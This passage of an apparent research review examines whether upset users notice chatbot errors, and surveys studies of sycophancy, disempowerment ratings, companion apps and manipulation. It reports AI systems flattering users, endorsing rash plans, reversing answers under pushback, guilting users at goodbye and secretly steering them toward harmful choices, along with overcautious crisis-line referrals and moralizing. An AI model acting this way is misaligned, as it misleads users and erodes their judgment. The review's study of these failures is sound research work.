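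Some of Llama's medical failures were easy to spot, because it sometimes answered an emotional medical question by referring the user to crisis support. If the parent asked about a fever and got a helpline number, she would know she still had no answer. An evaluation may score this the same as a wrong answer of 39°C stated confidently, but she is much more likely to notice the referral.

### Encouraging premature decisions

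Upset people often ask whether they should do something, and emotion seems to matter more for these questions. In August 2026, Shin, Han and colleagues, in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions*, tested six commercial models with three simulated users who were about to do something rash. One was an office worker who earned about $75 a month from essays and planned to quit his job to write full time. Another wanted to borrow money to expand an online shop after a single profitable month, and the third wanted to emigrate without a job or a visa plan. Each asked the model to confirm that this was a good choice, then pushed back on the reply and asked to hear that it would be fine.

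The researchers gave the models the same facts in three ways. In the "cold" condition (unrelated to cold-tuned models), all the facts came in one unemotional message. In the neutral condition, they were spread over several unemotional messages. The distress condition used the same number of messages as the neutral one but added burnout, loneliness or desperation. The researchers ran each combination six times, for a total of 324 conversations. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the replies from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more encouragement and fewer warnings.

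The average score was 12.2 in the cold condition, 18.6 in the neutral condition and 31.5 in the distress condition. The 12.9-point rise from neutral to distress was highly significant (95% confidence interval: 6.1 to 19.7). The difference between cold and neutral was not significant, which suggests that emotion mattered more than the length of the conversation.

| Model | Neutral | Distress | Change |
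|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 (not significant) |

Because Gemini 2.5 Flash had also judged its own replies, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescore all 324 conversations. Its scores showed a similar rise of 13.9 points, and again no significant change for Claude Opus 4.8. Two people who scored a sample of 72 items ranked them in roughly the same order as Gemini had, but gave scores about 24 points higher.

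The meaning of the 12.9-point rise is less clear. Encouragement and warnings balance at a score of 50, and most of the models scored below that with distressed users, so they were still mainly discouraging them. The human coders scored more generously, though, and on their scale the average reply to a distressed user would be slightly encouraging. Supportive tone is also one of the score's eight items, and a model that went from the lowest to the highest mark on it would gain 12.5 points without changing its advice. Part of the rise could therefore be an appropriate response to a user who has just described burnout. The sample is also narrower than 324 conversations suggests, because they all follow the same three stories.

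Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, used simpler outcomes, such as whether the model sided with the user. They gave nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the same situations with different social cues. Some of the situations came from Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and readers decided they were. Emotional pressure often made the models more likely to side with the user, while an instruction to judge independently tended to make them less likely to. The woman who argued with her sister may get a more flattering verdict if she sounds distraught than if she describes the same argument calmly.

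### Newer models and longer conversations

*SyPS* and the factual tests mostly used small or older models, and models change quickly. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and makes up fewer facts, but is slightly more often too discouraging or moralizing. The table's results for Sonnet 4.6 may therefore be a poor guide to its successor.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where another AI played the user and sent five messages. They scored sycophancy separately from failure to acknowledge the user's feelings, so kindness did not count as a fault. With ordinary instructions, the rate of sycophancy failures ranged from 26.2% of scenarios (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because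 the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and preferred ones that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. About 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, so tests with a single message would miss most of them.

Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy but made them colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its rate of failing to acknowledge feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. For GPT-6-Astra, the first rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and the second rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A third set of instructions, to be both firm and warm, reduced sycophancy to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6-Astra without making either model colder. The researchers wrote this third set with their own scoring rules in mind, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that developers can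 avoid much of the trade-off by aiming for both qualities.

The scenarios in *FIGS* have no calm versions for comparison, so they can't isolate the effect of distress. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used matched conversations, but it compared distress alone with distress combined with a delusion, such as a belief that the AI is a god. When the simulated user was delusional, four open-weight models confirmed the delusion to some degree in 41% to 61% of their replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in fewer than 5%. When the user was only distressed, every model stayed below 6%, partly because a user without a delusion gives the model little to confirm. But the models differed widely under the same conditions, as models also did in the study of premature decisions, so it is risky to apply an average across models to any particular chatbot.

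No published study appears to have tested whether models from late 2026 make more errors on the same factual questions when the user is frightened. A developer could run this test in a day without recruiting participants. Until one does, a company that sees more uncorrected errors in distressed users' conversations can't tell whether those users miss more errors or the model makes more.

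## Interpreting objections and ratings in real conversations

In Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance, users objected to the chatbot's answers in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas such as health, work and money. Relationship problems tend to upset people, so this seems to count against the idea that distress makes users less likely to object.

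In the same study, Claude was sycophantic (it gave in to users or flattered them) in 18% of the conversations where users pushed back and in 9% of those where they didn't. If objections mostly corrected the chatbot, the rate should have been lower in the conversations that contained them.

Logs record what users typed and which buttons they pressed, but not the errors they noticed and didn't report. Researchers who analyse logs also rarely know which answers were wrong, so logs are only indirect evidence of error detection. No published log study appears to compare how many errors distressed and calm users catch.

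### Objections to right and wrong answers

Anthropic did not check whether the users who objected were right. Suppose Claude tells the woman who argued with her sister that they both seem to have said hurtful things, and she replies with a long list of everything her sister has done since they were children. Her reply counts as pushback, even though Claude's first answer was sound. Anthropic names criticism of Claude's first assessment and a "flood of one-sided detail" as kinds of pushback that tend to produce sycophantic replies.

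The invented figures below show three ways disputes could rise from 150 to 210 per 1,000 answers. Here, d' measures how well users' stated objections, rather than their private beliefs, separate wrong answers from right ones.

| Situation | Wrong answers | Wrong answers disputed | Right answers disputed | All disputes | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other topics | 200 | 110 | 40 | 150 | 1.77 |
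| Relationships, if users catch more errors | 200 | 170 | 40 | 210 | 2.68 |
| Relationships, if users dispute more right answers | 200 | 110 | 100 | 210 | 1.28 |
| Relationships, if the chatbot makes more errors | 320 | 176 | 34 | 210 | 1.77 |

A company that saw only the total could not tell whether its users had become better at catching errors, worse at it, or neither.

The last row has some support, because Claude was sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. Spirituality conversations had a higher rate, at 38%, but relationship conversations were more common and made up about a third of all the sycophantic ones. But much of this sycophancy may have come after the user objected, in which case it can't have prompted the objection.

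Anthropic thinks pushback causes sycophancy, because Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard to stay neutral when a user disagrees after telling only one side of a story. That is plausible, but sycophancy could also cause pushback. Some users may object because Claude has just flattered them and they want a franker answer.

Anthropic's measure of sycophancy also accounts for some of the difference. Its automatic grader considered, among other things, whether Claude maintained its position when challenged. Claude can fail that test only if the user pushes back, so it has one more way to be counted as sycophantic in conversations with pushback.

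Pushback also explains little of the sycophancy in relationship advice. Users pushed back 6 percentage points more often in relationship conversations, and sycophancy was 9 points more common when users pushed back. Multiplying the two gives about half a point, while the gap in sycophancy between relationship conversations and the overall average is 16 points. Unless pushback affects Claude much more strongly in relationship conversations than elsewhere, something else must matter more, perhaps that Claude hears only the user's side of the story.

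All these figures depend on how accurately Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the conversations. Anthropic checked a small share of the labels by hand, on conversations that users had shared, and warns that the model may still have misclassified some. If the model missed one in ten conversations with pushback and wrongly flagged one in ten without it, the true rate would be about 14% rather than 21% for relationships, and about 6% rather than 15% for other topics. The real difference between them could then be larger than the measured one, but more than half of the conversations labelled as pushback on other topics would contain none.

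### Training Claude to hold its position

Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the patterns it had found, to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. For each conversation, the model in training produced two replies, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and gave new models the first part of each, presenting the earlier replies as their own. This is a hard test because Claude tries to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it also improved on other topics. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its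 answer back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic acknowledges that many things change between models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The choice of test conversations may also have exaggerated the improvement. If Opus 4.6 was among the older models whose failures Anthropic collected, it was tested on conversations it was already known to handle badly.

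Opus 4.7 showed less progress on a broader test, Anthropic's general behaviour audit, which measures both how often a fault occurs and how severe it is. Its sycophancy score was about the same as those of earlier Claude models, according to a press report, *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Anthropic's expert testers still found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback".

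Oversight that relies on users depends just as much on whether the model changes its answer when the user is right. If the parent writes that she remembers 38°C from a leaflet, Claude needs to drop its wrong answer of 39°C. Training a model to resist objections could make it less likely to correct its own errors, and a sycophancy score would not measure this. In its study, Anthropic does not report how often the retrained models accepted valid corrections.

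### Vulnerable users and answers that could mislead them

The largest study of how chatbots might lead users astray is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?* They analysed 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of "disempowerment". By their definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom shows whether any of this has happened, so they mainly measured the potential for it:

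- Reality distortion potential: Claude could give the user a false picture, for instance by confirming that her sister is a narcissist.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, such as whether she is a bad sister.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for instance by asking Claude to write the message that ends the relationship and sending it unchanged.

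Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as routine coding, leaving about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion potential. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential for reality distortion occurred in about 1 in 1,300 of all conversations, for value judgment distortion in 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in 1 in 6,000.

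The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that they expected to raise the risk: treating Claude as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or immediate danger, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, and vulnerability that was at least mild appeared in roughly 1 in 22. Of everything in the study, the vulnerability rating comes closest to measuring emotional load, but it covers people's circumstances as well as their feelings, so a lonely person in a good mood could count as vulnerable.

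Conversations with more vulnerable users more often had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and the other three factors showed mostly the same pattern. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, all four factors were also associated with more signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted against her values. These associations were strongest for attachment and for treating Claude as an authority, which suggests that a user's bond with the chatbot may matter more than her distress.

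Some of the apparent tendency of vulnerable users to miss more errors comes from the rating instructions. The rater had to treat the same kind of validation as more serious when the stakes were high, and the instructions list mental health crises among the high-stakes situations. A false reassurance could therefore get a worse rating when the user was in crisis than when she was calm. The same model also rated the user's vulnerability and Claude's behaviour from the same text, so its rating of one could affect its rating of the other.

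The instructions also treat the user's objections as a reason to lower the rating. Suppose Claude tells two people the same falsehood, and one answers "that doesn't seem right" while the other thanks it. The first conversation may get a mild rating or none, and the second a moderate or severe one. Sharma and colleagues report that pushback was rare in the conversations rated more serious, though somewhat more common when users were delegating actions. This is to be expected, since the rating had already moved many of the conversations with pushback into lower categories. For the same reason, nobody can calculate from these conversations how many errors users catch.

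The ratings also differ from a count of wrong answers. Under the instructions, the model uses its "best judgment" of expert consensus without researching every claim, so it could miss errors that it would have made itself. The instructions also exclude wrong calculations and faulty code. Claude had no way to know other people's thoughts and motives, so ratings of claims about them take into account how confident it sounded. If Claude declared that a user's husband was deliberately manipulating her, after hearing only her side, this could count as reality distortion potential even if it was true. That makes sense in a study of risk, but a user who objects to such a statement has not necessarily caught an error.

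To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations. Opus 4.5 matched that person's level exactly in 74% of them and came within one level in 96%. This is decent agreement on a subjective scale, but 50 conversations are too few to show how often the model wrongly reports something as rare as severe vulnerability. If it gave that label to just one ordinary conversation in 1,000, nearly a third of the conversations it labelled severe would be mistakes.

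### Thumbs-up ratings and later regret

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This was true for all three kinds of potential and across subject areas.

Ratings were lower when users had acted on the advice and it seemed to have gone wrong. Some sent Claude-written messages to partners, former partners or relatives, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs of such actions, or of value judgments that were not the user's own, had fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief were still rated better than average.

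This difference matters a good deal for oversight because someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain about it, whereas someone who regrets a message knows something went wrong, even if she may find out too late to prevent the damage.

Regret is an unreliable sign of error, though. Someone who sends her sister a sensible apology and gets an angry reply may regret sending it and blame the chatbot, even though the advice was good. The low ratings also partly result from how the researchers identified these cases, which was often by the user's expressions of regret. The finding about value judgments is even weaker, because the researchers could not find a real example to test that part of the classifier.

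The number of such cases is also uncertain. Signs of actions that went against the user's values appeared in 0.018% of the main sample, or about 1 in 5,500 conversations. This figure excludes users who regretted a message but never returned to that conversation to say so.

Ratings leave out users who don't press a button, which can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose 1,000 calm users receive a wrong answer and 400 of them notice. If 5% of those who notice press thumbs-down and 2% of the others press thumbs-up, the company receives 20 negative and 12 positive ratings, an approval rate of 38%. Suppose 1,000 distressed users also receive a wrong answer and 400 notice, but only 1% of those who notice press thumbs-down. The company then receives 4 negative and 12 positive ratings, an approval rate of 75%. Judging by approval rates, the distressed users seem to have been fooled twice as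 often, although the same number noticed the error in both groups.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Over roughly the same period, a growing share of the rated conversations had disempowerment potential or a vulnerable user. Users may have come to like potentially harmful replies more. Alternatively, as models improved at coding and similar tasks, fewer people may have bothered to report basic failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause.

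They also tested whether users' apparent liking for such replies carries over into training. Developers often decide which behaviour to reward by using a preference model, which scores replies according to what people are likely to prefer. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that could lead a chatbot to give a disempowering reply, kept the 360 most likely to do so, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets of these replies. If the model tended to score disempowering replies higher than others, their share of the selected replies should have risen as the sets grew, and if it scored them lower, their share should have fallen, but it hardly changed.

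So this preference model neither strongly rewarded disempowering replies nor filtered them out. Anthropic had trained it to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it did not simply copy the pattern in the thumbs ratings. The researchers also found that their automatic grader sometimes treated similar replies differently for no apparent reason, which could have hidden a modest preference in either direction.

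### Experiments with flattering replies

We can't tell from a log how the same user would have rated a franker reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They randomly assigned participants to receive either a sycophantic reply, which approved of what the person had done in a conflict, or a non-sycophantic one, which disapproved.

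In the first two experiments, participants imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. Forum readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. (This version of GPT-4o predated the overly flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.) One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from an AI or a person. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

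The table shows how much higher or lower ratings on a 1-to-7 scale were after sycophantic replies. "Willingness to repair" combines apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to be from AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
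| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. After a non-sycophantic reply, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in their letter, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and in the live chat were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and according to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, they used such words about as often for the non-sycophantic one. This is fairly good evidence that many people don't recognise flattery when they receive it, although nobody asked them directly whether the reply was flattering.

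The experiments with imagined conflicts come closest to having a right answer, because the forum's readers had already given a verdict. Participants preferred the reply that contradicted it, so a company relying on their ratings would have favored the wrong reply. But the verdict reflects the moral views of one online community, and the researchers deliberately chose four posts on which GPT-4o disagreed with it.

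The live chat shows that a chatbot can make people judge themselves more or less favorably, but it doesn't show which judgments were correct, because nobody had judged who was right. The researchers instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat participants' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they had done. It probably scolded some people who had done nothing wrong. If they rated it lower for that, they had caught an error, and if they came to feel guilty, they were relying on it too much.

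None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from approval making people more self-righteous and how much from criticism making them less so. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in response, accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but notes that questions of method and interpretation remain. It calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of training on user preferences. Sharma and colleagues' test of a preference model only weakly supports this, since the model didn't clearly favour disempowering replies.

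A warm tone made no detectable difference to people's judgments of the conflict. In the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, a warm chatbot seemed to make people agree more with wrong answers. Perhaps tone matters less when the reply also tells people whether they behaved well, because they care so much about the verdict.

The experiments provide little evidence about distress. The researchers chose fairly minor conflicts for the live chat to avoid upsetting anyone, and they screened out 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited, mostly because those people had no suitable conflict to discuss. A woman in a bitter argument with her sister might welcome approval even more than these participants did. She might also be too angry to accept criticism, in which case a franker chatbot would change her mind less than it changed theirs.

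### Getting a better measure from logs

A company could learn more from its logs by starting with answers that specialists can check, such as fever thresholds, medication doses and legal deadlines. The specialists would mark each answer right or wrong without seeing how the user responded. A separate rater would judge the user's emotional load only from what she wrote before the answer, because her objection might make her seem angry. The company could then calculate, separately for upset and calm users, how often they disputed wrong answers (the hit rate) and right answers (the false-alarm rate).

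Comparing how often distressed and calm users dispute wrong answers would require many conversations. If one answer in fifty is wrong, specialists would have to check 10,000 answers to find 200 errors, and users might dispute only a few dozen of those. The comparison would also be imperfect, because upset people ask different questions and may get gentler replies. Matching conversations on the question asked and the tone of the reply would help with both problems but leave fewer conversations to compare.

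Outside researchers have had little chance to do this kind of work because companies keep most of their logs private. Anthropic has begun to let some of them study how people use Claude. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Independent researchers could check the labels and choose questions that a company might prefer to avoid.

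## Testing what people notice in companion and emotional-advice chats

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai let people form a friendship or romance with a chatbot character. Their users are the most likely to be attached to the system itself, which could weaken oversight. An attached user might trust the companion too much to notice an error, or might notice it and let it pass. Most research on these apps examines whether users become lonelier or more dependent. A few studies record what users noticed, but this was usually the chatbot's bad memory or emotional pressure rather than wrong facts, so they are only indirect evidence about error detection.

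### Faults that users notice and forgive

De Ruiter (2026), in *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, interviewed 11 people who had an important relationship with a companion on Replika or ChatGPT. One participant, Sabrina, knows what ChatGPT cannot carry over between conversations, so she excuses it for forgetting. She is less forgiving when her husband forgets, because she assumes he wasn't paying attention. Georgia sometimes gets angry when her companion tells her something untrue, but she gives it "a lot of leeway that I wouldn't give a human". Both women noticed the faults, but someone who attributes a falsehood to how her companion works has little reason to report it.

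A third participant, Chloe, told her companion when a reply was hurtful, but she would never press the button that requests a different one, because she felt she was speaking with someone. A company that counted only button presses would miss the objections she made in the chat.

Eleven volunteers, most of them from online companion communities, are not enough to show how common these reactions are. People with no particular bond to a chatbot also forgive its mistakes. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people to react to mistakes they already knew about. 40% described a biased answer as a minor error, and about 18% said the same of a factual mistake. To attribute forgiveness to attachment, researchers would have to show that attached users forgive more than these participants did.

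Companion users can be discerning about how their companions use memory. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight people about what their companions remembered and forgot. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. Another said he wanted an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold ones. A third, whose conversations ran to about 1,000 turns, was satisfied with a reference to the past only if its details matched what had happened.

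These users already knew the right answer, because they knew what they had told the companion and how they felt that day. But the parent with the feverish baby could have used the same companion for years and still not know the right temperature.

Long use may well make people better at noticing that a companion has changed. Teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) wished a character still used its familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation after an update. But none of these studies followed the same people to see whether they caught more factual errors with experience. Comparing long-term users with new ones would not settle this, because people annoyed by the errors may have quit. Those who stayed could be more forgiving even if experience had not changed them.

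Complaints on Reddit count against the idea that attachment stops people from complaining. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (Vidler and Middleweek, 2026) examined 14,081 posts and comments about Replika from 2017 to the start of 2021, selected with keywords for faults and closeness. About half contained "intimacy language", such as "I love" or "best friend", but this measure is crude because "relationship" and "trust" also count. Chatbots of that period also made more obvious mistakes than current ones. In *Technically Love* (2026), 20% of Reddit posts about companions described unwanted behaviour by the chatbot, which includes unwanted sexual messages as well as false statements and memory failures. Both studies cover only faults that somebody noticed and chose to write about, so neither can show what share of errors users catch.

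### Trust, heavy use and dependence

Donated conversations show more directly how much people defer to a companion. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) had three to five people label each of 114 transcripts from Character.AI and Replika. In 22 transcripts, the user treated the companion's personal advice as credible. In 13, the user let the companion settle an emotional question, such as whether she was "overthinking" a relationship problem.

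The paper calls these behaviours signs of "emotional overreliance", which differs from overreliance in the sense of accepting a wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues did not judge whether the advice was right, so a user who trusted sound advice got the same label as one who trusted bad advice.

Two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked at heavy use and dependence on a larger scale. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports on the 28-day trial of 981 ChatGPT users. Its main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, even after adjustment for their starting levels. Those who trusted it more were also more dependent.

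The researchers randomly assigned the topics and whether people typed or spoke, but not how long people talked or how much they trusted the chatbot. Lonely people may have talked for longer. Few participants were strongly attached to the chatbot. After the first week, the average dependence score across participants was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the trial and adds an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations and a survey with 4,076 responses. A few users accounted for a large share of the emotional conversations, and people who saw ChatGPT as a friend sought support from it more often. An average across all users could therefore hide a serious problem among the most attached users.

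Error detection was not a main outcome of either study, and neither tested whether a bond with a chatbot affects how well people catch its errors. Attached users might plausibly check less, because dependent users tend to trust the chatbot more, and in the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to open an independent source. This inference combines two correlations from different groups of people. *Technological folie à deux* goes further and argues that a bond with a chatbot may be the strongest obstacle to judging its answers dispassionately.

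### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Across three collections of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

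They then tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply. The farewells were simulated, although the abstract mentions "real farewells". Two people sorted the replies into six manipulative tactics, including guilt, hints at something the user would miss, and descriptions of the character physically holding the user back.

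Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app, used none. These figures are based only on the wording of the replies, so they don't show that the companies intended to manipulate anyone.

To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion that ran on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and got either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one. They rated how manipulative it seemed and said whether they would stop using the app.

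| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Reacted negatively, among those who wrote back | Readers' intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | Not coded | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 4% | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 33% | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 11% | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 6% | 48 |
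| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 21% | 70 |

The best-known result is that manipulation increased engagement up to 14 times, measured by the number of messages. The longest average stay was about six times the ordinary one.

Readers rated all five manipulative replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, but the hint, which kept people longest, did not make them any more likely to want to quit or to warn others. They could recognise the tactic when asked about it, but they didn't seem to resent it. A company that relied on complaints would learn about the reply about grabbing the user's arm but not about the hint, much as thumbs-up ratings can miss harmful replies that users like.

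It is less clear what people noticed during the chat, because the researchers asked them about their anger, guilt, curiosity and enjoyment, but not about manipulation. Curiosity explained some of the extra time people stayed after the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages they sent after all five replies. Enjoyment explained neither, so people weren't staying because they enjoyed the chat.

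The participants' messages are better evidence of whether users speak up. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these participants repeated that they were leaving and 43% were polite about it, but only 15% showed discomfort or pushed back. Even when the chatbot said "Please don't leave, I need you!", 54% replied politely.

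These participants had chatted with the chatbot for only fifteen minutes. Someone who has used one for a year might be even gentler with it, or blunter, as people often are with family. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. This suggests the tactic doesn't require a bond, but ten extra minutes of small talk is too little to test the effect of attachment.

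Some participants complained outside the chat, where the app's own logs would not record it. One posted a screenshot of the farewell on Reddit, and another called the chatbot "possessive and clingy" in the discussion that followed.

### Hidden aims in financial and emotional advice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make three imaginary decisions each, whereas the farewell experiments didn't ask for any. One group chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The other decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that probably didn't exist or, in the emotional decisions, blaming oneself.

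Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to help the user. A second had a hidden instruction to promote one of the harmful options, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

In the table, a harmful shift means a participant's favourite changed from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. The last three rows count people who mentioned signs of influence in their comments afterwards.

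| Result | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful shifts, neutral chatbot | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Harmful shifts, hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Harmful shifts, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |
| Mentioned influence, neutral chatbot | 0 of 40 people | 1 of 39 |
| Mentioned influence, hidden aim | 5 of 38 | 3 of 37 |
| Mentioned influence, hidden aim and tactics | 11 of 38 | 4 of 41 |

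(The paper's abstract gives slightly different percentages for the financial decisions with the neutral chatbot and the hidden aim.)

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to manipulate about money than about emotional problems. Across all three chatbots, harmful shifts were more common in the financial decisions, at 49.4% compared with 32.2% in the emotional ones. The statistical test treated each person's three decisions as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result, but the difference is large enough to remain after correcting for this.

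But the same gap appeared with the neutral chatbot, which wasn't trying to manipulate anyone, so the relevant comparison is how much the hidden aim added. For the two manipulative chatbots together, it raised the rate of harmful shifts by about 32 percentage points in the financial decisions and 29 in the emotional ones. The paper doesn't test that three-point difference, and a rough calculation gives it a margin of error of at least 13 points either way. In relative terms, the increase was larger in the emotional decisions, where harmful shifts roughly tripled, than in the financial ones, where they roughly doubled. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either kind of decision is more open to manipulation.

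The difference in noticing is also uncertain. With the manipulative chatbots, 16 of 76 people mentioned influence in the financial decisions and 7 of 78 did in the emotional ones. The paper compares the chatbots within each kind of decision but doesn't compare the two kinds with each other. In a simple test, the difference is right around the usual threshold for significance. If it held up, it would be worrying, because people would be less suspicious in the conversations where they are most likely to be upset.

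These counts probably understate how many people noticed something, because nobody asked participants directly about hidden motives. But they are unlikely to reflect general complaints, since only one of the 79 people with a neutral chatbot mentioned influence. Most people who talked to a manipulative chatbot called it helpful.

Becoming suspicious of the chatbot didn't clearly protect people. The chatbot with the list of tactics drew the most suspicion in the financial decisions, yet it caused about as many harmful shifts as the one without the list. A better test would be whether the people who became suspicious were the ones who resisted, but the paper doesn't report this.

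The experiment also does not compare distressed people with calm ones. A person can make a decision about an emotional topic without being distressed, and the researchers deliberately excluded people with mental or physical illnesses and used imaginary problems. Someone calmly advising an imaginary person about a quarrel is a poor stand-in for someone who has just argued with her sister.

People with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts in the financial decisions, which bears on the idea that anxiety works by lowering confidence. But self-esteem was one of 27 personal and background factors in the analysis, enough that one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. Self-esteem made no clear difference in the emotional decisions.

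### From manipulation to wrong facts

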